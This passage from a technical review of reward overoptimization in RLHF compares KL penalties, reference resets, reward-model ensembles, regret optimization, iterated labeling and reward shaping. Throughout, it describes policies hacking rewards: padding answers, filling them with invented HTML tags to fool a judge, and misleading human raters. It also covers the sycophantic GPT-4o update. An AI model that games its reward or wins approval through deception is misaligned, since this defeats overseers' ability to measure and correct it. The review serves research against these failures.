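| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The policies exploited the judge even though it had access to the correct answer. Without regularization, the smaller model learned to fill its output with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its score from the judge rose sharply while its accuracy fell. The larger model ended up solving almost nothing. The gradient norm grew as the exploitation began, as the theory predicts.

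With the rule, there was much less to exploit. The KL penalty then only hurt performance, lowering the smaller model's score by eight points. The gradient penalty still helped, apparently by keeping the policy from concentrating on the easy formatting rewards. The comparison with KL is less rigorous here than on AlpacaFarm, because the researchers used a single KL weight of 0.05 without tuning it.

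On MATH, a harder set of problems with a rule-based reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with the gradient penalty and 54.8% without regularization. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unregularized model fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest group of questions but rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. That is a loose use of the term, since the model was neglecting hard problems rather than getting credit for wrong answers.

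### Moving the anchor forward

The same paper offers an explanation for why reference resets, an existing technique, work when they seem as if they shouldn't. Training uses an ordinary KL penalty, but every 200 steps or so the current policy becomes the new reference model. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. The table gives win rates against reference summaries for open Pythia and Qwen models.

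| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter one with a fixed reference. But by the compounding argument, $k$ rounds at penalty weight $\beta$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta/k$, so resets should have no benefit beyond that of a weaker penalty.

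The researchers tested this prediction by comparing resets at a weight of 0.3 with a fixed reference at 0.06, which should match after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar by then, but the gold score was much higher with resets. No fixed weight did as well. Lowering the weight to $\beta/k$ in round $k$, while keeping the original reference, closed only part of the gap.

Two policies can have the same proxy reward and very different true rewards. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives the good response earns a proxy reward of 1, and so does one that gives the exploiting response a third of the time and the ordinary response otherwise. Their true rewards are 1 and −0.33. The compounding argument identifies the policy that exact optimization would reach, but a neural network trained for a limited time may settle on another policy with a similar score.

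Ackermann and colleagues think that resets make the policy settle in a flatter region. In their runs, the reward rose quickly after each reset and the gradient grew. Once the reward levelled off, both the gradient and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses shrank. They attribute this to a known tendency of stochastic gradient descent to drift towards flat regions late in training. The next reset anchors the policy in a region where the reward model is more accurate, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original model would not hold it there. Waiting longer between resets improved the results, which fits this explanation because the gradient keeps shrinking after the reward has stopped rising.

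However, resets made no real difference for the larger Qwen model on summaries, and on AlpacaFarm at 3 billion parameters they did worse than a fixed reference, at 49.2% against 52.8%. They also don't limit the total distance from the starting model. The runs that compared reset intervals lasted 1,500 steps, or seven resets at the usual interval, which is too few to tell whether the gold score would fall with more resets.

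## Third view: use several reward models and distrust their disagreement

Developers can also look for a reward model's mistakes by comparing its scores with those of other reward models. Human comparisons determine the scores fairly well for the kinds of responses that people compared. For unusual responses, many scores are consistent with the data, and which one a model gives depends partly on accidents of training, such as its random starting values. Reward models trained separately on the same comparisons should therefore give similar scores to ordinary responses but different scores to unusual ones. An exploit that depends on one model's mistake would show up as a disagreement, which training can penalize. The policy could then move far from the starting model as long as the reward models gave its responses similar scores.

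### Three ways to combine the scores

A reward-model ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores the training code combines into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of a response:

$$R_{\mathrm{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\mathrm{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\mathrm{var}} = R_{\mathrm{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\mathrm{mean}}\right)^2$$

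The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much disagreement costs.

Suppose five reward models score the responses from the three-response example, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The true rewards are 0 for the ordinary response, 1 for the good one and −1 for the exploiting one.

| Response | The five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
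|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploiting, one score 4 points too high | 3, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.2 | −1 | −1.48 |
| Exploiting, one score 12 points too high | 11, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1.4 | −1 | −10.12 |
| Good, one score 2 points too low | −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.28 |

A policy trained on the first model alone would learn the exploit in either version. Averaging prevents this when the mistake is smaller, but with the larger mistake the exploit's mean score is still 0.4 points above the good response's. By the compounding formula, the exploit would then overtake the good response after about 285 updates, compared with 11 under the first model alone. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the exploit below even the ordinary response.

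The last row shows that caution can penalize a good response. One reward model scores that response too low, so taking the minimum ranks it below the ordinary one. The variance penalty also lowers its score, but still ranks it above the ordinary one.

Taking the minimum score works if at least one model doesn't overrate the exploit, and it has no weight to tune. None of the rules helps if every model overrates the same response. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported such shared errors in 2023, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that adding models to an ensemble with a common bias only brings its average closer to the biased score.

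The scores must also be comparable, because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If one model's scores were all five points lower than the others', the minimum would nearly always be that model's score, and the ensemble would behave like a single model. Developers can avoid this by shifting each model's scores so that all the models have the same average score on a shared set of responses.

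All three rules are related to a single formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show. Imagine an opponent who may give some models more weight than others to make the combined score as low as possible, but pays a price $b$ for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest total of score and price is

$$-b\,\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/b}\right)$$

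When the penalty $b$ is very large, the weights stay equal and the formula gives the mean. As $b$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by $2b$, and this approximation is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

At $b = 1$, the formula gives the exploiting response −0.78 in both versions, so the size of the one mistaken score hardly matters. The corresponding variance penalty, with $\lambda = 0.5$, gives −10.12 for the larger mistake, although no model scored the response below −1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models could produce a score below the lowest one. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution in more detail. Even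 the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

Hahami and colleagues also propose setting $b$ equal to the KL penalty weight $\beta$, so that developers no longer need to choose $\lambda$. At a KL weight of 0.01, this would make $\lambda$ equal to 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used values such as 0.1 and 0.5 at the same KL weight. Hahami and colleagues tie the two weights only for simplicity and allow a separate factor between them, so developers would still have to tune that factor.

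### The first experiment with language models

Coste and colleagues adapted the design of Gao and colleagues. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Because human labelers often disagree, they also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained proxy reward models of three sizes on these labels, mostly with 44 million parameters.

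The five models in each ensemble shared the same pretrained network, data and settings. They differed only in random seed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Even so, in best-of-n sampling, some of the five led to overoptimization and others didn't. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't predict which ones would, so a developer couldn't have avoided the problem by picking the most accurate model. The model with the worst held-out loss was one of those that didn't lead to overoptimization.

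For best-of-n, the team sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the single-model average with clean labels and 70% to 75% higher with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean eventually did with noisy labels.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which held the policy well below the gold scores that the ensembles reached. The team extended one run with the smaller weight from the usual 3,000 steps to 10,000, and the ensembles' gold scores remained steady.

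The experiment doesn't fully explain what the KL penalty added. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, so the policy was moving towards responses they disagreed about. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%, and adding the KL penalty reduced it only slightly. The KL penalty therefore probably helped by controlling errors that all five models shared, rather than their disagreement.

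After PPO with noisy labels, the policy trained with the variance penalty got a higher gold score than policies trained on single reward models on 63% of prompts. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy, the figure was again 63%, compared with 56% for the policy trained on the mean reward. Going from three reward models to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

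In the sample answers, training on ensembles reduced padding but did not make the small model reliable about facts. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model named the right airport and then repeated itself at length, with several versions of "It is a major hub for a variety of airlines". The policies trained on ensembles gave shorter answers with less repetition. However, the one trained on the minimum put the airport 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put it 70 miles east of the city. The real distance is about 14 miles.

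These results come from one dataset and one gold model. The reward models also stayed fixed during training, and Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would help as much if developers regularly retrained them on new comparisons.

Using more varied judges doesn't necessarily make their average score safe to optimise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for a mathematics answer was the average judgement of four language models from different families, including the model being trained. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but after an initial improvement, accuracy on GSM8K fell while the reward continued to rise. This is evidence against relying on an average, though it leaves open whether penalising disagreement would have worked.

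### Cheaper ensembles and substitutes for them

The main practical objection to ensembles is that they need more time and memory. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, found that an ensemble of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models took about four hours to train and 1.54 seconds to score a batch, compared with about one hour and 0.38 seconds for a single model. With a fixed amount of memory, each model in an ensemble must also be smaller, and smaller reward models are usually less accurate. Several alternative designs are meant to keep the benefit of an ensemble while using fewer resources.

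| Design | What developers train | Work to score a response | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Several networks | One pass through each network | – |
| Shared trunk, several heads | One network with several output layers | One pass | Variety, since all heads use the same features |
| Low-rank adapters | A small add-on for each member | One pass for each member | Some variety, and little scoring time saved |
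| Averaged weights | Several networks, merged afterwards | One pass | The measure of disagreement |
| Last-layer uncertainty | One network | One pass and a short calculation | Any second opinion on familiar responses |
| Mixture and merge | One enlarged network, merged afterwards | One pass | The measure of disagreement |

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested a shared trunk, in which one network processed each response and three linear output layers scored it. PPO used the lowest score. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this design gave gold scores similar to those of a full ensemble of three models and avoided the overoptimization that a single model caused. It also needed only one pass through the training data, while each member of the full ensemble was trained for three.

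But an error in the shared features can skew every head's score in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on summarization found disagreement between heads to be only weakly related to the reward model's errors. They suggest that ensembling may work better on the more open-ended questions in their data.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are small sets of extra weights added to a large network that otherwise stays fixed. Each ensemble member has its own adapter but shares the large network, so only one copy of that network has to be in memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, object that developers still have to train every adapter and score every response once per member. Unlike separate output layers, adapters can change the network's internal features,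 which may be why an earlier comparison that Fu and Xue cite found adapters more effective against reward hacking.

WARM (weight averaged reward models) merges several reward models into one by averaging their weights, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. But the merged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize. That score also isn't the exact average of the members' scores, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights.

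Zhang and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Its last layer turns a vector of features $e$, computed from the prompt and response, into a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. If the training data rarely included some combination of features, they say little about the weights for it. The proposed measure of uncertainty is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_j e_j e_j^\top$$

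where the sum covers all the responses in the preference data, $c$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ now sets the width of a confidence interval. Suppose there are two features, $c$ is 1, and the data contain 100 responses with features (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). Then $M$ has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is $b/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10$b$, for a new response of the common kind and $b/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71$b$, for one of the rare kind. The matrix can be inverted before reinforcement learning begins, so the extra cost per response is small.

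They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on a dialogue dataset and a Reddit summary dataset, and used both GPT-4 and human labellers to judge the answers. Subtracting this uncertainty from the reward beat a three-model ensemble with a variance penalty by 39.5% to 31% on dialogues and 64% to 26% on summaries, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The ensemble's members had only 3 billion parameters each, so that their total size would roughly match the single 7-billion-parameter model. The result therefore favours the last-layer method for a given amount of memory, but an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models might have done better.

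Their complete method, AdvPO, is less cautious about individual responses. It finds the plausible last-layer weights that make the policy's responses as a whole score lowest relative to a set of reference responses. On summaries, it beat an ensemble of five adapters by 84% to 16%. Much of its strength there probably came from the good reference summaries, since it also beat a version without them by 74% to 17%.

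The last-layer measure detects unfamiliar responses, so it can miss a wrong score when the response is familiar. For example, if a reward model has learned from thousands of comparisons to favour long summaries, a long summary will look familiar and its inflated score will appear reliable. The theory behind the measure also assumes an infinitely wide network whose features are good enough that most of the error comes from the last layer.

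Fu and Xue's mixture-and-merge design, first posted in December 2025, puts the variety inside one network. They make eight copies of certain layers of the starting model. During training on preferences, one copy processes every token, and a router selects which of the other seven also contribute. They then merge the copies into one, using weights tuned on 1,000 comparisons. The merged model takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary reward model but is just as fast to use.

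With six of the seven optional copies active, the resulting policy beat those trained on four-model ensembles. It won 22% of comparisons and lost 17.6% against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward, and won 28.3% and lost 11.5% against the one trained on the minimum. With four copies active, it lost to the policy trained on the mean. Its gold score still peaked and then fell, so some hacking remained. The baseline was also weak, since the ordinary reward model agreed with people on only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing. The design needs a test with larger and more accurate reward models.

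### Use in large training runs

Google has used these ideas in its Gemma family of open models. For the first generation, *Gemma* (2024) describes a single reward function trained on human comparisons. To limit reward hacking, the team had a stronger model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among its sources of reward, along with code execution results and known answers to mathematics problems. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, far more than the policies in the experiments above, but the report doesn't say how much the averaging reduced reward hacking.

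Google trained its translation models, which also have up to 27 billion parameters, on what *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) calls an ensemble of reward models. The ensemble combines two learned measures of translation quality, a count of overlapping text, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model. Training adds their contributions, which is closest to the mean rule, and the report describes no penalty for disagreement. Such a penalty would make less sense here than among copies of one reward model, because these scores measure different qualities and can disagree without any of them being wrong, as when an accurate translation sounds unnatural.

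No public document appears to describe a large training run in 2025 or 2026 that penalized disagreement between reward models. Developers may use such penalties without saying so, since many publish little about their rewards. Some have reduced the need for these penalties by choosing tasks with checkable answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its team used only prompts whose answers a program could check, to avoid training a reward model whose noise might dominate the training signal.

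## Fourth view: correct the reward instead of restraining the model

Limiting how far the policy moves leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. It caps the harm they can do, but it also prevents some real improvement. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such limits obscure the deeper question of what the policy should optimize. On this view, developers should improve the reward and let the policy optimize it without restricting how far the policy moves.

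### Allowing for errors in the scores

Wang and colleagues propose treating the reward model's scores as a best guess. For each prompt, they consider every set of scores that differs from the reward model's by at most $\delta$, summed over all responses.

The standard way to handle such uncertainty is to choose the policy with the best worst case. The worst case for a policy is that its most likely response is overrated by the full $\delta$, so the method maximizes the average score minus $\delta$ times the highest probability. This favors policies that spread probability across several responses.

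Wang and colleagues minimize regret instead. Regret is the gap between the chosen policy's reward and what the best policy would have earned under the same scores. It is largest when a response that the policy seldom gives turns out to be underrated. If response $i$ is really worth $\delta$ more than its score, a policy that always gave it would gain $\delta$, while the current policy gains only $\delta\pi_i$. The worst-case regret is therefore

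$$\max_i\big[r_i + \delta(1-\pi_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$$

Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta$ is 2. The worst-case method gives the top two responses 50% each. Minimizing regret gives them 75% and 25%, because it relies more on the reward model's ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that when this ranking is correct, the regret method gets at least as much true reward as the worst-case method.

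But an exploit is often a response that the reward model ranks too high. In the three-response example, the scores are wrong by 4 points in total, all on the exploiting response. With $\delta$ set to exactly 4, the regret method gives that response 75% of the time and the good one 25%, for a true reward of −0.50. A larger $\delta$ brings the three probabilities closer together, but even equal probabilities give a true reward of 0, less than the starting policy's 0.30. The solution depends only on the scores, not on how rare the exploit was under the starting model.

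In practice, training begins at the starting model and moves away from it gradually. The practical algorithm adds a bonus to each sampled response's score, then applies an ordinary GRPO update without a KL penalty. The bonus is largest for high-scoring responses that the policy seldom gives, which discourages the policy from concentrating on a single response. $\delta$ grows with KL divergence from the starting model, on the assumption that the scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that model.

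Wang and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter policy with each of several methods, using five random seeds. They measured the gain in gold score over the starting model. The table gives the highest gold gain each method reached and the proxy gain at that point.

| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
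| Ensemble, penalizing disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Penalty on unsupported tokens (Dai and colleagues) | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Worst-case method | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The regret method has a modest lead over GRPO, but the team used the gold model, which a developer would not have, to estimate the initial $\delta$ and tune the other settings. The ensemble also ran without a KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles need a small one under PPO. Under every method, the gold score could still fall once the policy had moved far enough.

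### Fresh labels from the current policy

A more direct repair is iterated RLHF, in which people compare responses from the current policy, the reward model trains on those comparisons, and reinforcement learning resumes with the new scores. An exploit that was too rare to appear in the original data becomes common as the policy learns it, so labelers see it. In the three-response example, the exploiting response appears in about one pair in 500 from the starting policy and in almost one pair in four by update 40.

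Gao and colleagues estimated how much this could help. In their PPO runs, the gold score roughly followed $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, and $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty's weight. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with a newly trained reward model, the total becomes

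$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\,d\log k$$

The last term is the gain from iterating. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6, $\beta$ is 0.2 and the policy moves a distance of 10, which is 100 nats. One round ends with a gold score of 1.39, which is past its peak. Four rounds add 0.2 × 10 × log 4, or 2.77, to that score and end at 4.17. Doubling the number of rounds to eight would add another 1.39.

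The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up from one round to the next. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, since that would imply unlimited improvement, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. The estimate also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. Random noise in the scores lowers $\alpha$, because selecting for a high score partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, and each new reward model has its own noise.

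Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting model. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at those distances whenever the researchers had reset the policy to the starting model in each round.

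Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, which reduces overoptimization even without iteration. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first-round model, so labeling a recent policy's outputs seems to matter too. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

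The result fits Gao and colleagues' estimate less well than the flattening gains might suggest, because their formula describes a policy that continues from where the previous round ended. When Wolf and colleagues trained that way, the policy over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. By then its responses had lost much of their variety, which left reinforcement learning few different responses to learn from. Restarting from the original model avoided this, but then the distances don't accumulate across rounds, because each round starts from the same point. The policies and reward models were very small. With reward models of 160 million parameters, starting each round from a blend of earlier policies did noticeably better, so restarting from the original model may matter less at larger scales.

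### Reweighting the old labels

New human labels are slow and expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tries to get some of the benefit from the original comparisons. A reward model that can't fit every comparison has to accept some errors, and ordinary training accepts them where they matter least for the starting model's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* instead retrains the reward model with a weight on each comparison,

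$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write each of the two responses, the comparison counts four times as much. With unlimited data, this weighting gives the reward model that best fits the current policy's responses. But when data is limited, a few comparisons can outweigh all the rest, and no weighting can help with a kind of response that never appears in the data.

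On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages of this method, compared with 62.9% for PPO. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 64.9% with GRPO to 79.8% with this method. The gains on chatbot prompts were only three or four points.

It is doubtful how much of this comes from the weights. The team raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so a pair of responses that had become $e^{40}$ times as likely would count only 4% more than an unchanged pair. A power of 0.03 would make that pair count about 3.3 times as much, but this setting performed no better. The method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-seed comparison, the win rate was 59.6% for PPO, 67.5% for PPO with only the moving reference, and 71.7% for the full method. About two thirds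 of the gain came without any change to the reward model, which fits Ackermann and colleagues' finding a year later that resetting the reference helps.

### Flattening the scores

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and transform its scores before they reach PPO. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that has an upper bound, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

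$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference response to the same prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference, as the reward model estimates it.

Subtracting the reference score puts the policy on the steep part of the sigmoid curve when training begins. If a typical response scores 5, then without the subtraction, an improvement to 6 raises the reward only from 0.993 to 0.998. With a reference score of 5 subtracted, the same improvement raises it from 0.50 to 0.73. The curve flattens at higher scores. A lead of 6 points over the reference gives a reward of 0.998, and a lead of 10 points gives almost the same, so pushing scores to extremes adds very little reward.

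In the three-response example, with the ordinary response as the reference, the rewards of 0, 1 and 3 become 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95. The exploiting response's lead over the good one was twice the good one's lead over the ordinary one, and now the two leads are about equal. Under the compounding formula, the true reward peaks at 0.80 instead of 0.59, around update 255 instead of 32. The exploiting response overtakes the good one after 515 updates instead of 57. Much of this delay occurs because smaller gaps slow every change, but the higher peak is a real gain. But flattening doesn't change the ranking, so the exploit still takes over with enough training.

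Fu and colleagues tested PAR with PPO on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set, as judged by another language model.

| Reward used | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
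| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR greatly improved the final model but not the best model reached during training. A developer who knew when to stop would have done as well with the raw score, so PAR's practical value is that it makes the choice of stopping point matter much less. PAR also kept working over a second pass, while rescaling and averaged weights did not. Fu and colleagues expect that reward hacking would still appear with long enough training.

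Some of PAR's benefit may be specific to PPO. Large rewards make PPO's value network harder to train, and the team found that PAR kept this training much more stable. With GRPO, which has no value network, they saw no reward hacking even with raw scores, and PAR helped only slightly.

### Removing a known bias

When developers know what a reward model overvalues, they can try to remove that preference from the score. Length is the best-known example. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two output layers that share features, and the sum of their outputs has to predict people's choices. One term in the loss rewards the first output for correlating with length and penalizes the second for any correlation with it, positive or negative. Another term keeps the two layers' weights orthogonal. After training, developers discard the length output and keep the other, which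 is meant to measure quality.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between quality score and length dropped almost to zero, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when people had preferred the shorter response, the quality score ranked it higher only 45.4% of the time, which is better than an ordinary reward model's 39.3% but still worse than guessing. The method measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, which may hide a remaining bias toward the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

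Eight college students then compared policies trained with the quality output against policies trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit length penalty. Chen and colleagues matched the policies for average response length to reduce the effect of the students' own preference for long or short answers. The students preferred the policies trained with the quality output at all three lengths tested, and by a wider margin for longer responses.

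*ODIN* did much worse in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. After one pass of PPO, its win rate was 0.0%, and its responses were about four times as long as the starting model's, longer than under any other method. Its best checkpoint reached 69.0%, similar to the other methods' best checkpoints. Removing the quality output's correlation with length on ordinary responses evidently didn't prevent PPO from training the policy to produce long responses that the quality output scored too highly.

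*ODIN* also offers some evidence on whether a stricter per-update limit would help. Narrowing PPO's clipping range improved results by around 2.5 points on a scale where 50 means parity with the starting model. The compared policies had similar response lengths, so the narrower range seems to have done more than slow training down. The pattern became hard to interpret when the reward was also capped, and *ODIN* did not compare policies at equal proxy reward.

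### Searching for unknown faults

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a second policy to find faults that, unlike length, nobody has thought of in advance. This policy receives a high reward for responses that the target reward model scores above the starting model's average but that another reward model scores very low. The team keeps the responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly and pairs each with an ordinary response that the target had scored above average. The ordinary response counts as the preferred one, so no person has to label the pair. The team then trains a new reward model on the original data plus about 1,000 of these pairs.

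The search found flaws in leading reward models. One with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, one with 70 billion gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and one with 340 billion gave them to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively.

After two rounds of search and retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, though the best result improved only a little. The procedure also tripled the computation required, and adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search misses any response that all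 the reward models overrate, since it relies on their disagreement.

### When people's judgments are the flaw

All these repairs use human preferences, or a stand-in for them, as the standard. Gao and colleagues point out that overoptimization can also arise because labels differ from what people actually want, a source their experiments leave out. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In an experiment with a gold reward model, the labels are correct by definition, so the favorable results for iterated RLHF are little evidence that it solves this problem. If labelers prefer the exploiting response, training on new labels will keep its score high.

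In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in question answering and programming. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. RLHF led people to approve more of the model's answers, but it did not make the answers correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in question answering and 18 in programming.

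A later critique on the forum LessWrong reported serious bugs in the experiment's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When the critics corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original conclusion. A model still has an incentive to mislead whenever winning approval is easier than being correct, but this experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces the behavior.

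The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a better-documented case because it happened in a real product. The following month, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually. One was a reward based on users' ratings, which OpenAI said sometimes favor more agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

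This is the company's diagnosis, not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. But the ratings came from real users, and more of them would probably have strengthened the same preference. OpenAI responded partly by changing how it approves releases. It said it would treat behavior problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch, even when ratings and user trials looked good.

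## Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

The first view holds only if the KL penalty steers training towards better policies. If the penalty just ends training sooner, a developer could drop it and use an early checkpoint instead.

In the idealized updates of the earlier sections, a KL penalty can do no more than stop training early. Every policy that unpenalized training passes through is also the optimum for some penalty weight, so stopping at the right update gives the same result as the penalty. Any extra benefit must come from features of real training that the idealized updates leave out, such as shared parameters, noisy gradients and responses too rare to appear in any batch.

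Plotting true reward against KL divergence from the starting model, for runs with and without a KL penalty, can show whether the penalty does more than stop training early. If it doesn't, penalized runs will end on the same curve as unpenalized runs, but at a lower KL divergence. If it does, they will reach a higher true reward at the same KL divergence.

### The curves of true reward

Gao and colleagues measured such curves in the gold-model experiments described in the first section. They started with GPT-3 models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the demonstrations collected for InstructGPT. They trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of the 100,000 labeled pairs and kept the rest as a test set. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

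Their estimate for iterated training used the PPO formula below, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a different one:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

As before, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, not penalty weights.

The gold score peaks where its derivative with respect to $d$ is zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For PPO, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d$. The coefficients in the table are illustrative, not fitted.

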